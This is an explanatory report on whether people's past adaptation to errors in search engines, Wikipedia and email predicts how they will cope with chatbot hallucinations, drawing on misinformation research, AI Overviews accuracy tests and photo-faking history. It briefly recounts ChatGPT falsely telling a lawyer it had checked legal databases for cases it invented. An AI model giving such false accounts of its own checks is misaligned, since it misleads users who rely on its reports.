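# Does past adaptation to unreliable information tools predict adaptation to AI errors?

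## The argument from past adaptation and how to test it

Search engines, Wikipedia and email have carried false and manipulated material for most of their history, and people have kept using them. Some writers use that history to predict how people will adapt to errors by large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They expect users to grow more careful, companies and institutions to build defences, and the harm to settle at a level most people can tolerate. Critics reply that AI errors lack the features that made the older errors manageable.

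### Four errors compared

In May 2005 an unregistered editor wrote in Wikipedia that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the assassinations of John F. and Robert F. Kennedy. This was vandalism, an edit meant to disrupt or damage a page. Everyone who opened the article saw the same false sentence and could have deleted it, but nobody did until September. That one deletion corrected the page for every later reader.

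A manipulated search result, by contrast, starts with a website owner who works out what the search engine rewards and designs a page to match. The search engine then makes a ranking error, placing a false, irrelevant or manipulated page above better ones. The searcher can still see the rival results and their addresses, and the owners of those rival sites have a strong reason to complain.

Spam is bulk email that nobody asked for, and a scam email is spam that tries to get the recipient's money or passwords. The sender mails one message to a vast number of addresses and needs only a few replies. A recipient may notice an odd address or request, but the mail provider has more evidence because it can see the same text arriving in thousands of mailboxes.

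A chatbot can invent a citation without anyone intending to deceive. An LLM builds its answer by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a plausible fake title as easily as a real one. A false or invented statement that an LLM presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) recounts the case of two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing non-existent court opinions from ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received a reply that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way to consult.

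Such an error may appear only once, in wording that only one user sees. It becomes public only if someone passes it on. For example, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that American libraries noticed a rise in requests for nonexistent books in May 2025. AI systems had suggested the titles, and newspapers including the *Chicago Sun-Times* had printed them in summer reading lists.

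The old and new kinds of error also mix. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 article from the New York Times, describes an experiment by BBC podcast co-host Thomas Germain. He published a blog post about a fictional hot-dog-eating championship and listed himself first. A day later, Google's answer to a question about the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists put him first and cited the championship. Google replied that its protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most examples of this sort involve searches nobody would really make.

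### The premises

Written out, the "we coped before" argument runs as follows.

1. Search engines, Wikipedia and email were unreliable.
2. People and institutions contained the harm while they went on using these tools.
3. The causes of that containment still operate.
4. AI errors are similar to the earlier errors in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore people and institutions will contain the harm from AI errors as well.

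This is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general pattern, in which two domains are alike in known respects and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. Such reasoning never guarantees its conclusion, and it is safer when the conclusion is modest. Much less historical evidence is needed to support the claim that people *can* contain AI errors than the claim that they *will* do so without unusual effort and before much damage occurs.

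The argument assumes that the earlier tool was unreliable, which is wrong if early warnings about it were exaggerated. If the tool was mostly reliable from the start, people had nothing to adapt to, and its later good reputation is not evidence of how they cope with an unreliable tool.

A critic of the containment claim would look for losses that continued or grew after the public stopped worrying. Complaints can die down just because people get used to a tool's errors. Magnus, a philosopher who has studied Wikipedia since the 2000s, writes that some worries about it were never answered and that "we got over them". Magnus's blog post *It took me years to write it* (2023) considers the same future for AI, in which people accept the errors and nobody fixes them. The post also includes a reply from Jim Hendler, who drew the same comparison between Wikipedia and AI in a talk but pointed out that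 Wikipedia's culture and practices had changed to meet some of the objections. Both may have happened, but getting used to errors doesn't reduce the harm they do. Only the change in practices counts as adaptation here, meaning a lasting change that reduces the harm an unreliable tool does while people keep using it.

The claim about causes can be tested more practically. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that misinformation is rare in rich democracies because of journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals, and their professional norms. One test is whether those people are still working and who pays them. Oumi, an AI startup, cites a study in which visits to media sites fell by more than half between early 2024 and early 2026. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* blames AI-written search summaries for cutting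 off publishers' traffic, which Google denies. If the accusation is right, these summaries are weakening journalism, one of the causes that limited earlier errors.

The remaining issue is similarity, where it is easy to count the wrong things, as a line of British court cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable for a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because the drinker had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to a lift that collapsed after negligent repairs. But the principle did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Although a crane has far more in common with a lift than ginger beer does, the chance to inspect decided whether the principle applied.

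The philosopher Mary Hesse turned this thought into two conditions. The similarities must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and we must not know of anything essential to the original case that the new one lacks. According to the encyclopedia, the causal condition is too strict as a general rule, because good analogies in mathematics involve no causes. The condition seems fair for a forecast about adaptation, because the argument already relies on a claim about what limited the earlier harm.

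Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, offer a way to apply such conditions to technologies. They ask where in human activity a technology acts, what logic it uses to organise its material, and what mechanism it works through. A card catalogue and a search engine share a logic because both point to a source with an address and an author. An LLM also helps people find things out, but it infers an answer from patterns across its training text, and the link to individual sources is lost. The three Google researchers call this loss structural, meaning that it follows from the mechanism, and they doubt that adding links to the answer fully repairs it. Other consequences are contingent, meaning that they depend on choices companies or governments could still make. The researchers concede that the line between the two is open to dispute. The opacity of LLMs, for example,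 might be inherent, or it might reflect a failure to invest in auditing and to publish training data. The distinction matters because institutions can remove a contingent difference, but they need another defence against a structural one.

### Users, institutions and norms

"People adapted" can mean at least three things. User adaptation means that readers become better at noticing, checking or discounting errors. Institutional adaptation means the filters, moderation, staff, rules and penalties that stop or repair errors. Norms are shared expectations about what people may rely on, cite or pass on, and about who must check it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) similarly divides the study of AI hallucinations into individuals, groups and society.

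A good record at one level is poor evidence about the others. Suppose a mail filter deletes every scam before it reaches the inbox. Losses fall even if the inbox's owner would have believed every message. That weakness would not show up in the loss figures until the owner met the same scam somewhere without a filter. A very good filter may even leave people with less practice at spotting scams.

People adapted to digital photo editing mostly through norms. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, discusses the philosopher Dominic Lopes's observation that trust in photographs survived even though digital tools made pictures easy to alter and film largely disappeared from newsrooms and forensic laboratories. Lopes's explanation is that people who use photographs as evidence regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Viewers did not have to get better at spotting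 fakes. A norm of this kind only works on someone with a reputation to lose, so it can't work on a chatbot. It can work on the lawyers who filed the chatbot's citations, who did have reputations to lose and were fined by the judge.

Magnus lists five ways in which people decide whether to believe something they read online. They consider the authority of the source, whether the style sounds expert, whether the content is plausible, whether the source is right about things they already know, and whether other sources agree. Magnus argues that chatbots frustrate all five to some degree. The most interesting failure is in checking a source against what one already knows. In 2023 ChatGPT could give a good account of a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and then go badly wrong about a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention. A reader who tested it on the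 familiar argument would then have trusted its mistaken account of the thesis. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the example shows that users would need to learn which of their old habits still work.

### A formula for harm

Since the three levels act at different points, it helps to have one account in which to enter them all:

**Harm = errors produced × share that passes the filters × share that is believed or acted on × cost of each**

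The number of errors produced is the number of uses multiplied by the error rate. Each share applies to the errors left after the previous step, and the cost is an average over the errors that people believed or acted on. Institutions mostly affect the filters, and users mostly affect the share believed. Norms can affect either, depending on whom they require to check. The residual harm, which is the harm that remains after adaptation, also includes losses from the defences, such as moderators' time and genuine email blocked by a spam filter.

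Here is an example for an imaginary chatbot. All the numbers are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Errors produced | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Share that passes the filters | 50% | 50% |
| Share believed or acted on | 20% | 30% |
| Cost of each | $10 | $10 |
| **Harm** | **$100,000** | **$300,000** |

The error rate falls by more than half, but total harm triples, mostly because people use the chatbot five times as much and partly because they check it less, which is a natural response to a tool that has become more accurate. If they had stayed as careful as before, the harm would still have doubled. But harm per answer drops from 10 cents to 6, and five million answers presumably do more good than one million. So someone who says things are getting better and someone who says they are getting worse may both have the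 arithmetic right.

Real figures for the whole chain are hard to find, but a test by Oumi covers part of it. Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results, on 4,326 factual questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%. Even with that drop, total errors would rise if use grew by more than two thirds. The summaries also became harder to check, as the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from roughly 54% of the total to 40% (Oumi's own figure for the later round is 39%).

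The test's questions come from SimpleQA, a benchmark whose makers deliberately chose questions that at least one AI model had gotten wrong, according to The Decoder. Google objects that the benchmark contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The Miami Herald article gives Oumi's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which applies the error rate on these hard questions to Google's five trillion searches a year. The test did not compare the summaries with ordinary search results or measure how many people believed a wrong summary, so it helps estimate only the early terms of the formula.

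The share of errors that passes the filters depends on whether the filters miss the same ones. Shao compares defences against hallucination to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through if the holes line up. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same errors. Shared failures are a concern wherever one AI system checks another. Oumi, for example, used AI models as judges, and its staff checked a small sample of their verdicts by hand.

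### Which past cases to count

Even with perfect measurements of the past, someone has to decide which past cases are relevant. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that one can classify an event in various ways, and its probability may change with the classification. He argues that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

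One can reasonably group an LLM with Wikipedia as a reference work that alarmed teachers, with email as a cheap channel that fraudsters exploit, or with automated systems whose operators stop paying attention. Each grouping suggests a different forecast of how people will adapt to AI errors. The forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class?* observes that one can nearly always pick a reference class that gives the answer one wants.

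The broadest proposed reference class is all technologies that people feared would damage the mind. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) traces these fears back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates warns that writing will implant forgetfulness. The paper treats the past alarms as informative and as a reason for caution about the latest one, but denies that they prove it false. That seems right, because a class this broad mixes tools that worked in very different ways, and fears about memory have little to do with false citations. A narrower class, limited to tools whose errors were contained by a known cause that also applies to LLMs, would provide stronger evidence but contain far fewer cases.

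Any list of tools that people remember is also subject to a selection effect. If people adapted to eight of twenty unreliable tools (another invented number) and gave up on the other twelve, someone looking around years later would find eight tolerable tools in daily use and conclude that adaptation always succeeds. Search, Wikipedia and email are among the survivors. People who make the argument rarely mention open comment sections on news sites, many of which publishers closed. But people abandoned some tools for reasons other than errors, so the true success rate is uncertain in both directions.

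The same effect operates within each case. The Seigenthaler hoax is famous because somebody found it, but a false sentence that no reader has questioned is still on its Wikipedia page and counts as accurate in the record.

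## The case that people will adapt to AI errors as they did before

The most careful defenders of this view are misinformation researchers who think the reach of misinformation has always depended more on who wants it than on how hard it is to make. They base their case on this rather than on the survival of Wikipedia or email. If they are right, AI that makes falsehoods easy to produce changes much less than people fear.

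### Demand for misinformation

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier examine critics' fears that generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individual readers.

The three researchers argue that extra supply would matter only if misinformation were scarce or if many people wanted more of it than they could find. But it was already plentiful and cheap to make before ChatGPT, and unlike good journalism, it was rarely behind a paywall. The average internet user still consumed very little of it. Most of the consumption came from a small group of very active users, who were distinguished by low trust in institutions or strong partisanship rather than better access. Similarly, people can find conspiracy theories online everywhere, but these theories are more popular in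 more corrupt countries.

The second limit is attention. A false post does no harm until somebody sees it, and people don't get more time to read when there are more posts. In the formula for harm, the number of errors produced could rise tenfold while the share that anyone reads falls to a tenth.

Better fakes may not help propagandists much either. Propagandists have had Photoshop for decades but often don't use it, because a cropped picture or an old one with a new caption is enough. Most people also get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would never see the improved fakes. AI makes tailored messages cheap to write, but the sender still has to pay to reach each voter, and studies of targeted political advertising mostly find small effects.

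### The 20-to-100 estimate

Journalists can use the same AI tools as propagandists. Since people read far more reliable news than misinformation, a small improvement to reliable news affects much more of what they read. Simon, Altay and Mercier say the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable content for AI to shift the balance towards misinformation. They take this figure from a 2022 paper by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier.

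Such a range can come from the small share of news that is misleading. Suppose people read and accept 1,000 news items, 990 reliable and 10 misleading. If AI makes the reliable items 1% more appealing, people accept about 10 more of them. The misleading items would have to become 99% more appealing for the same increase. If the split is 950 to 50, they would have to become only 19% more appealing. So a range of 20 to 100 fits a news diet in which 1% to 5% of items are misleading.

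The estimate concerns the balance between reliable and misleading content, though, and harm can grow while that balance improves. If both kinds of content gain 10%, people in the first example accept 99 more reliable items and one more misleading one. The 99 don't make up for the one if it persuaded somebody to stop taking a medicine. The threshold also drops quickly as errors become more common. Google's AI Overviews got 9% of Oumi's hard questions wrong, and at that rate the same calculation gives a factor of about 10.

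Simon, Altay and Mercier caution that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that they can't rule out a larger negative effect elsewhere.

### The 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population could vote in the 2023–2024 election cycle, and there was a widely quoted warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Simon and Altay reviewed what happened and found that AI-made material was a small part of the misinformation that researchers and fact-checkers had counted.

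| Place | Material counted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | under 1% |

Slovakia's 2023 election is the hardest case for Simon and Altay. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay side with researchers who attribute the result to distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling. That may well be correct, but the clip's effect remains unclear.

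Counts like these can miss fakes good enough to escape notice. Simon and Altay reply that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in the gap between polls and results. They say the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtler ones. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that the feared catastrophe did not happen in 2024 but warn against mistaking that success for stability.

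The two researchers have kept their main conclusion since 2023, but some of their reasoning has changed. In 2023 they and Mercier knew of no argument that AI would help misinformation massively more than it helped reliable news. In *Don't Panic Yet* they assume that misinformers benefit proportionally more from cheap, polished content, because newspapers worry about their reputations and hold back. That assumption doesn't require a factor of 20, but it weakens the idea that better tools help both sides equally.

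They also accept that conversations with LLMs can change people's minds, but they doubt that campaigns could get enough voters to have such conversations. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes later experiments in which chatbots persuaded voters more than television or video advertisements did. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon agrees that AI is persuasive but considers it a far smaller danger than elected leaders who ignore the rule of law.

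### Errors that nobody wanted

*Misinformation reloaded?* lists a fourth fear, that chatbots will mislead people who use them in good faith, but Simon, Altay and Mercier set it aside as outside their scope and too dependent on which chatbot version people used. They expected some users with low online literacy to be misled, but saw no clear route by which these mistakes would spread and endanger society. The paper therefore addresses deliberate manipulation but leaves out a tool's own errors, which are half of this report's question.

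The demand argument is little help with this half. Someone who asks a chatbot where to vote wants the right address. Limited attention doesn't screen out a wrong one, because the user asked for the answer and will read it. The error can also mislead many people without spreading between them, since thousands can ask the same question and each get a wrong answer. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, which appeared in the same journal two years later, traces hallucinations to technical weaknesses, such as gaps in the training data and conflicts between the documents a system retrieves. Partisanship and distrust, which explain much of the demand for human misinformation, don't contribute to these faults.

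In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay acknowledge that a chatbot often gives one answer where a search engine would offer several, and that it can present false statements with the same certainty as true ones. But they argue that friends and colleagues are often wrong too, and that people manage by considering whether what they hear fits what they already know, how good the arguments for it are, and how reliable the speaker is. Psychologists call this epistemic vigilance. Companies can also build in safeguards, such as linking to sources, refusing to answer on some topics, or giving a fixed reply when asked the date of an election. And voters come across so much other information that one wrong answer will rarely decide how they vote.

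As evidence that people are vigilant, Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, which covers more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants were good at telling false news from true, and when they erred, they tended to disbelieve true stories. But news stories often come with clues that a wrong voter registration deadline lacks, such as a familiar outlet or an obvious political slant. A wrong deadline can also keep people from voting without changing their political opinions, so firm party loyalty doesn't protect them. Simon and Altay expect people to trust LLMs more as the systems become more accurate, which would reduce the scepticism their argument relies on.

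Tests before the 2026 American midterm elections had mixed results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, although some search engines' AI summaries warranted more caution. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that chatbots pushed back on conspiracy theories but frequently gave inaccurate answers to questions about elections. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) also reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong. The pattern makes sense if chatbots do best on falsehoods that somebody has already debunked in public, because few people write debunkings of a wrong polling place.

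The Brennan Center's work also points to a limit of linking to sources as a safeguard, which is that a link helps only while someone maintains the page. Many of the broken links pointed to government pages, at a time when the Trump administration had removed publications on election security.

Users notice some of these errors. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of people said a chatbot had given them inaccurate information in the previous 30 days, although a third of them said this had happened only rarely. Optimists can take this as a sign that users are vigilant, but people can report only the errors they caught, so the survey can't show what proportion they missed.

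### Faked photographs

Simon, Altay and Mercier say that institutions have already adapted to film and photography, and they cite Habgood-Coote in support. Unlike the demand argument, this history includes a case in which fakes were common and people changed their practices in response.

Habgood-Coote is answering the philosopher Regina Rini, who worries about deepfakes, videos made or altered with AI. Rini thinks recordings act as a backstop for what people say, because speakers are more truthful when a video might contradict them. A video can serve as this check because viewers don't have to trust whoever filmed it. Once anyone can fake a video, viewers must trust its maker, and recordings no longer work as a backstop.

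Habgood-Coote replies that viewers were never that independent, drawing on the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's account of instruments. A person who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintain it, and is entitled to expect them to follow certain norms. Likewise, what we learn from a recording is only as good as the norms of the people who make, edit and distribute recordings, and those people have always broken some of them. On this view, deepfakes add to an existing problem, and they would have to become very common to ruin video as a source of knowledge.

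Faking was common in early photography, and a photography editor wrote in 1898 that "everybody 'fakes'". William Mumler sold portraits with ghosts added by multiple exposure, and after his trial in 1869 the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 Eugène Appert photographed actors in scenes of atrocities from the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government, and pasted in the heads of real participants. A historian in the 1930s still mistook these composites for unaltered photographs of staged events. When newspapers became able to print photographs directly in the 1880s, printers kept retouching them by hand, as they had done with engravings.

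According to the historian Andie Tucher, journalists themselves acted against faking. Reporters had once used "fake" as a neutral word for adding colourful details to a story. By the late 1890s they were presenting themselves as people committed to facts, and the word had become an insult. Press photographers followed them and made photojournalism a profession whose rules forbade manipulation. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) calls the American illustrated press of that period perhaps the best historical model for the future that people fear deepfakes will bring. By Tucher's account, photographers argued about standards, and there was no general collapse of trust among readers.

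This is good evidence that norms can limit fakery, but they worked slowly. In the 1920s and 1930s the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing "composographs", pictures of scandals that it assembled from photographs of actors and stock portraits. The norms also didn't correct an error that no photographer intended. Until the 1980s manufacturers calibrated film and its processing for white skin, so photographs misrepresented people with darker skin and often made their faces too dark to make out. A hallucination is more like this fault than like one of Appert's montages, because it comes from the way the tool was built.

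Goldberg's account suggests that the norms should apply to the companies that design and run a chatbot, since users can hold them to a standard as they would the maker of a thermometer. Press photographers adopted their norms partly because they were selling trust. AI companies have some of the same incentive, but they also sell speed and convenience, and users don't complain about errors they never discover. Habgood-Coote proposes turning "deepfake" into a term of criticism, taking down the tools that produce deepfakes and removing the financial incentives for deepfake pornography, rather than waiting for norms to appear.

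### Synthetic text and modified crops

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded TrueMedia.org to fight political deepfakes, puts more faith in markets. In a 2026 article for GeekWire, he compares hostility to AI-written text with the campaign against genetically modified food. Greenpeace attacked "Frankenfood" in the late 1990s, and the European Union effectively stopped approving new modified crops from 1998 to 2004. By 2025, herbicide-tolerant varieties covered 96% of American soybean acres. In Europe, the share of people concerned about modified food fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019.

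Etzioni expects AI text to follow the same pattern because many readers can't tell it from human writing, it costs almost nothing to produce, and voluntary labels will satisfy the minority who care. He also rejects the fear that synthetic text will overwhelm human writing and degrade the data used to train later models, because readers value curated text, publishers are closing off their archives, and standards are emerging for recording where a text came from. AI laboratories already pay for human writing because they see the danger. He doesn't deny that AI text is already doing harm. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has found more than 3,000 AI content farms publishing fake local news and propaganda, which Etzioni proposes countering with verification and gatekeeping.

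The comparison between modified food and AI answers is limited. People don't need to know whether corn syrup came from a modified crop if the syrup is the same either way, but a false answer that looks exactly like a true one is harmful because people can't tell them apart. The fall in concern about modified food may only mean that people got used to it. Misinformation is already easier to get than good journalism because it is free, and each publisher that closes its archive widens the gap. Curation will probably protect readers who pay for it, but it's less clear how much it helps people who use free chatbots.

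### Technology panics

Several of these arguments rest on the observation that people have panicked about new media before. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Grady and Castro describe a cycle with four stages. At first, few people know the technology and fears are low. Then campaigners, politicians and journalists raise the alarm. Fears subside as the public uses the technology and likes it, and finally the critics move on to something newer. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for suicides and murders, and in 1927 a physician at Heidelberg blamed jazz for tooth decay. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage and urged legislators to hold off on rules aimed at it.

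Such a record is a good reason to distrust alarm as evidence of danger, but it doesn't show why the harm stayed low. In one of Grady and Castro's own examples, people seem to have acted to reduce the danger. In 1942 the American musicians' union, afraid that records would put its members out of work, banned them from recording. Grady and Castro present this as a case of fears that faded once the public had embraced records, but the union wound down the ban after a Senate hearing, in return for royalties for the musicians.

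*Don't Panic Yet* uses a similar idea from the psychologist Amy Orben, who in 2020 described a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", a pattern of repeated overreaction that achieves little. Simon and Altay also suggest what caused past adaptation. They think education, regulation, social norms and innovation made radio propaganda and photo manipulation manageable, and that a trusted news source caught misleading its audience with AI would be ruined. These causes are plausible, and Habgood-Coote's history supports the one about norms. But Simon and Altay don't measure how much each contributed, so it's hard to say how much protection would remain if one of them weakened.

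Simon and Altay also concede that the warnings about AI and elections, even if exaggerated, may have helped keep the harm low. In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (2025), they allow that overreacting to AI's risks may do less harm in the long run than underreacting. If the warnings did help, the low harm in 2024 was partly due to people who refused to assume that society would adapt.

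## The case that AI is different, and the case that adaptation has to be built

Two groups of writers reject that assumption for different reasons. One group thinks AI errors lack the features that made earlier errors manageable, so the history of search, Wikipedia and email is a poor guide to them. The other group accepts the history as a guide but argues that past adaptation relied on laws, campaigns and institutions that people had to plan and pay for.

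### Cheap text and slow checking

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT within days of the chatbot's release in November 2022. In an explanation quoted by Shah and Bender (2024) in *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, the site said that the answers were often wrong but looked good, and that it often took a careful read by an expert to see that one was bad. People had posted thousands of these answers, which had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who looked after the site's quality.

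The argument from scale depends on how long an answer takes to write compared with how long it takes to check. Long technical answers used to take effort, which discouraged people who didn't know the subject. Suppose an answer takes 30 minutes to write and 10 minutes to check. One checker can then keep up with three writers. If a chatbot cuts the writing time to one minute, one writer can keep ten checkers busy, and the site falls behind on checking even if the error rate stays the same.

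This also weakens the claim that limited demand for misinformation keeps it harmless. Even if an answer misleads no one because no reader opens it, a moderator still has to open it. Swarms, groups of AI-run accounts that coordinate their posts, would add to moderators' work.

Stack Overflow later reversed the ban, and it took a strike by its volunteer moderators, followed by negotiations, to bring back a fairly strict policy. The site adapted quickly, but by refusing AI-generated text rather than checking it.

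Shah, an information scientist, and Bender, a linguist, also worry that errors will spread to the places where people go to check things. In August 2023 Bender shared a picture of a baby peacock on Facebook and took it down when two friends told her it was fake. The next day she searched Google for what the chicks really look like, and the same image and others like it were prominent in the results. The article quotes Rich Felkner, who called easily produced, plausible text "a DDoS attack on written knowledge", referring to attacks that send a website so many requests that genuine visitors can't get through. He argued that readers save effort by trusting sources they know, and that a flood of imitations makes this harder. The peacock is only one anecdote, though, and Bender's friends caught the fake.

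### Errors without an author

In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao argues that the usual defences against misinformation assume a human source. Fact-checkers rebut a claim that someone has made, and accuracy nudges remind people to consider whether a post is true before they share it. But a hallucination has no author who believes it or gains from it. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

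Shao arranges inaccuracies on a ring according to how much control people have over them. The lower part holds deliberate deception, badly written prompts and mistakes caused by well-meant safeguards. Hallucinations are at the top because nobody chooses the falsehood, even though a user starts the process by asking a question.

The framework then separates supply (how systems produce errors) from demand (how people receive them). Shao lists four problems on the supply side. Sometimes reliable knowledge doesn't exist yet, and sometimes the model can't access it. Outsiders can't trace how training led to a particular answer, and the final checks miss subtle errors such as fake citations. Fact-checkers can help with the last problem but do little about the other three. On the demand side, users contribute to errors by asking vague questions, and even people with good digital skills often judge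 answers superficially.

But a company can still be held responsible for an error that no person wrote. Air Canada faced the legal consequences when its chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. Shao also calls hallucinations structurally inevitable. That may be true, but it doesn't settle much, because people adapted to spam without eliminating it. Whether they adapt to AI errors depends on how many errors remain and who catches them. Shao cites limited evidence that ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of academic references on scientific topics with a settled consensus. He describes his framework as provisional and says researchers still need to test whether hallucinations are especially persuasive.

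### One answer in place of many sources

A tenant who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" into a search engine may get links to government offices, charities and companies that prey on people in trouble. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) argue that if an LLM blends those pages into one reply, the tenant no longer sees the range of organisations and can't learn to tell them apart. They call the effort of comparing sources "friction" and think search tools should preserve some of it.

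Their other main example is a search for a 24-hour advice nurse. In the United States, the right number depends on the caller's hospital or insurance plan. A librarian would ask about the plan, and a list of links would at least show the providers' names, but a chatbot would probably give a single number. The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) describes a real call that, after a long wait, reached a nurse who couldn't help because Bender's friend had the wrong plan. The example is weaker now that chatbots can ask follow-up questions.

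Search engines were giving answers as well as sources before chatbots arrived. In October 2021 Google answered a query about seizures with a list of actions from a University of Utah page, but left out the words "Do not" that introduced the list. The source was reliable, so a reader who judged the answer by its source would have trusted harmful advice. This complicates the analogy between search and AI, because "search" covers both listing pages and answering questions. Even if people learned to cope with the lists, that may not have prepared them for the answers.

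Psychology gives some reasons to expect people to keep believing errors that are stated fluently. People form stronger beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable. Human speakers reveal their doubts by hesitating, correcting themselves or saying "I think", while a chatbot can state a guess as smoothly as a fact. People also tend to ask questions when they are unsure, which is when they are most open to a new belief. Once they have an answer, they become less curious and give less weight to later evidence. If that is right, late corrections will help less than they seem to. However, companies can make chatbots express doubt, so the absence of these signals is partly a design choice.

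Simon and Altay replied that friends and colleagues are often wrong too. Emily Bender (2024), in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, rejects this comparison because people are accountable for what they say and others know roughly what each person is an expert in. Bender also doubts that links to sources solve the problem. A summary may leave out something important, it discourages readers from opening the links, and the format still gives the impression that every question has one answer.

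Bender goes further and says that LLMs give correct answers only by chance. That claim is hard to reconcile with AI systems' rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. But Bender's main objection doesn't depend on the claim, since it would apply even to a chatbot that was reliably right.

Bender also argues that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people trust it more and are less able to catch the remaining errors. In 1,000 answers, the worse system makes 500 errors and the better one makes 50. If people use both equally and each accepted error does the same harm, the better system does more harm overall only if users are more than ten times as likely to accept each of its errors. That could happen if they accept 5% of the worse system's errors and 60% of the better one's, but not if they already accept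 10% or more of the worse system's errors. However, people also use a better tool more. If they ask it five times as many questions, it does more harm once they are more than twice as likely to accept each of its errors.

Training users may not be enough to prevent this. Inoculation games and videos expose people to weakened doses of misinformation and make them better at detecting manipulation. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* warns that such training may work best on obvious falsehoods, while generative AI produces subtler ones.

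### Systems that respond and act

Unlike a spam email or a manipulated web page, a chatbot can reply to each objection a reader raises. It can also write a different message for each person, which makes it harder for a mail provider to spot a scam by its repeated text.

*Playing with the dials of belief* describes a chatbot's output as testimony. Settings such as the chatbot's memory and its manner towards the user can change how reliable that testimony seems, and so how much weight the user gives it. For example, a false statement may be more convincing from a chatbot that remembers the user's earlier conversations. Clinicians have begun to describe delusions that seem closely associated with long chatbot conversations, and the paper places these at the extreme end of a spectrum that starts with a gradual drift in belief. This account is a hypothesis. Companies choose many of the settings,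 so in Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton's terms, this difference between AI and older tools is at least partly contingent.

When an AI system acts without a person reading each step, users' scepticism no longer limits the harm. The system can book the wrong flight, for example, without anyone having to believe a false claim. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how institutions could come to depend on such systems without anyone intending harm. In their scenario, each institution hands over decisions because AI seems more efficient, the records become too complicated for people to supervise, and the institutions turn to AI auditors. The researchers still think society can adapt if it makes a deliberate effort.

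### Adaptation as planned work

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. By this definition, a company that makes its chatbot more accurate has modified the capability rather than adapted to it.

Advocates of adaptation argue that controls on AI models get harder to maintain over time. Training GPT-3, an early LLM, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, governments would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers, and users can cheaply remove some safeguards. Controls also block good uses, since a model that knows nothing about virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

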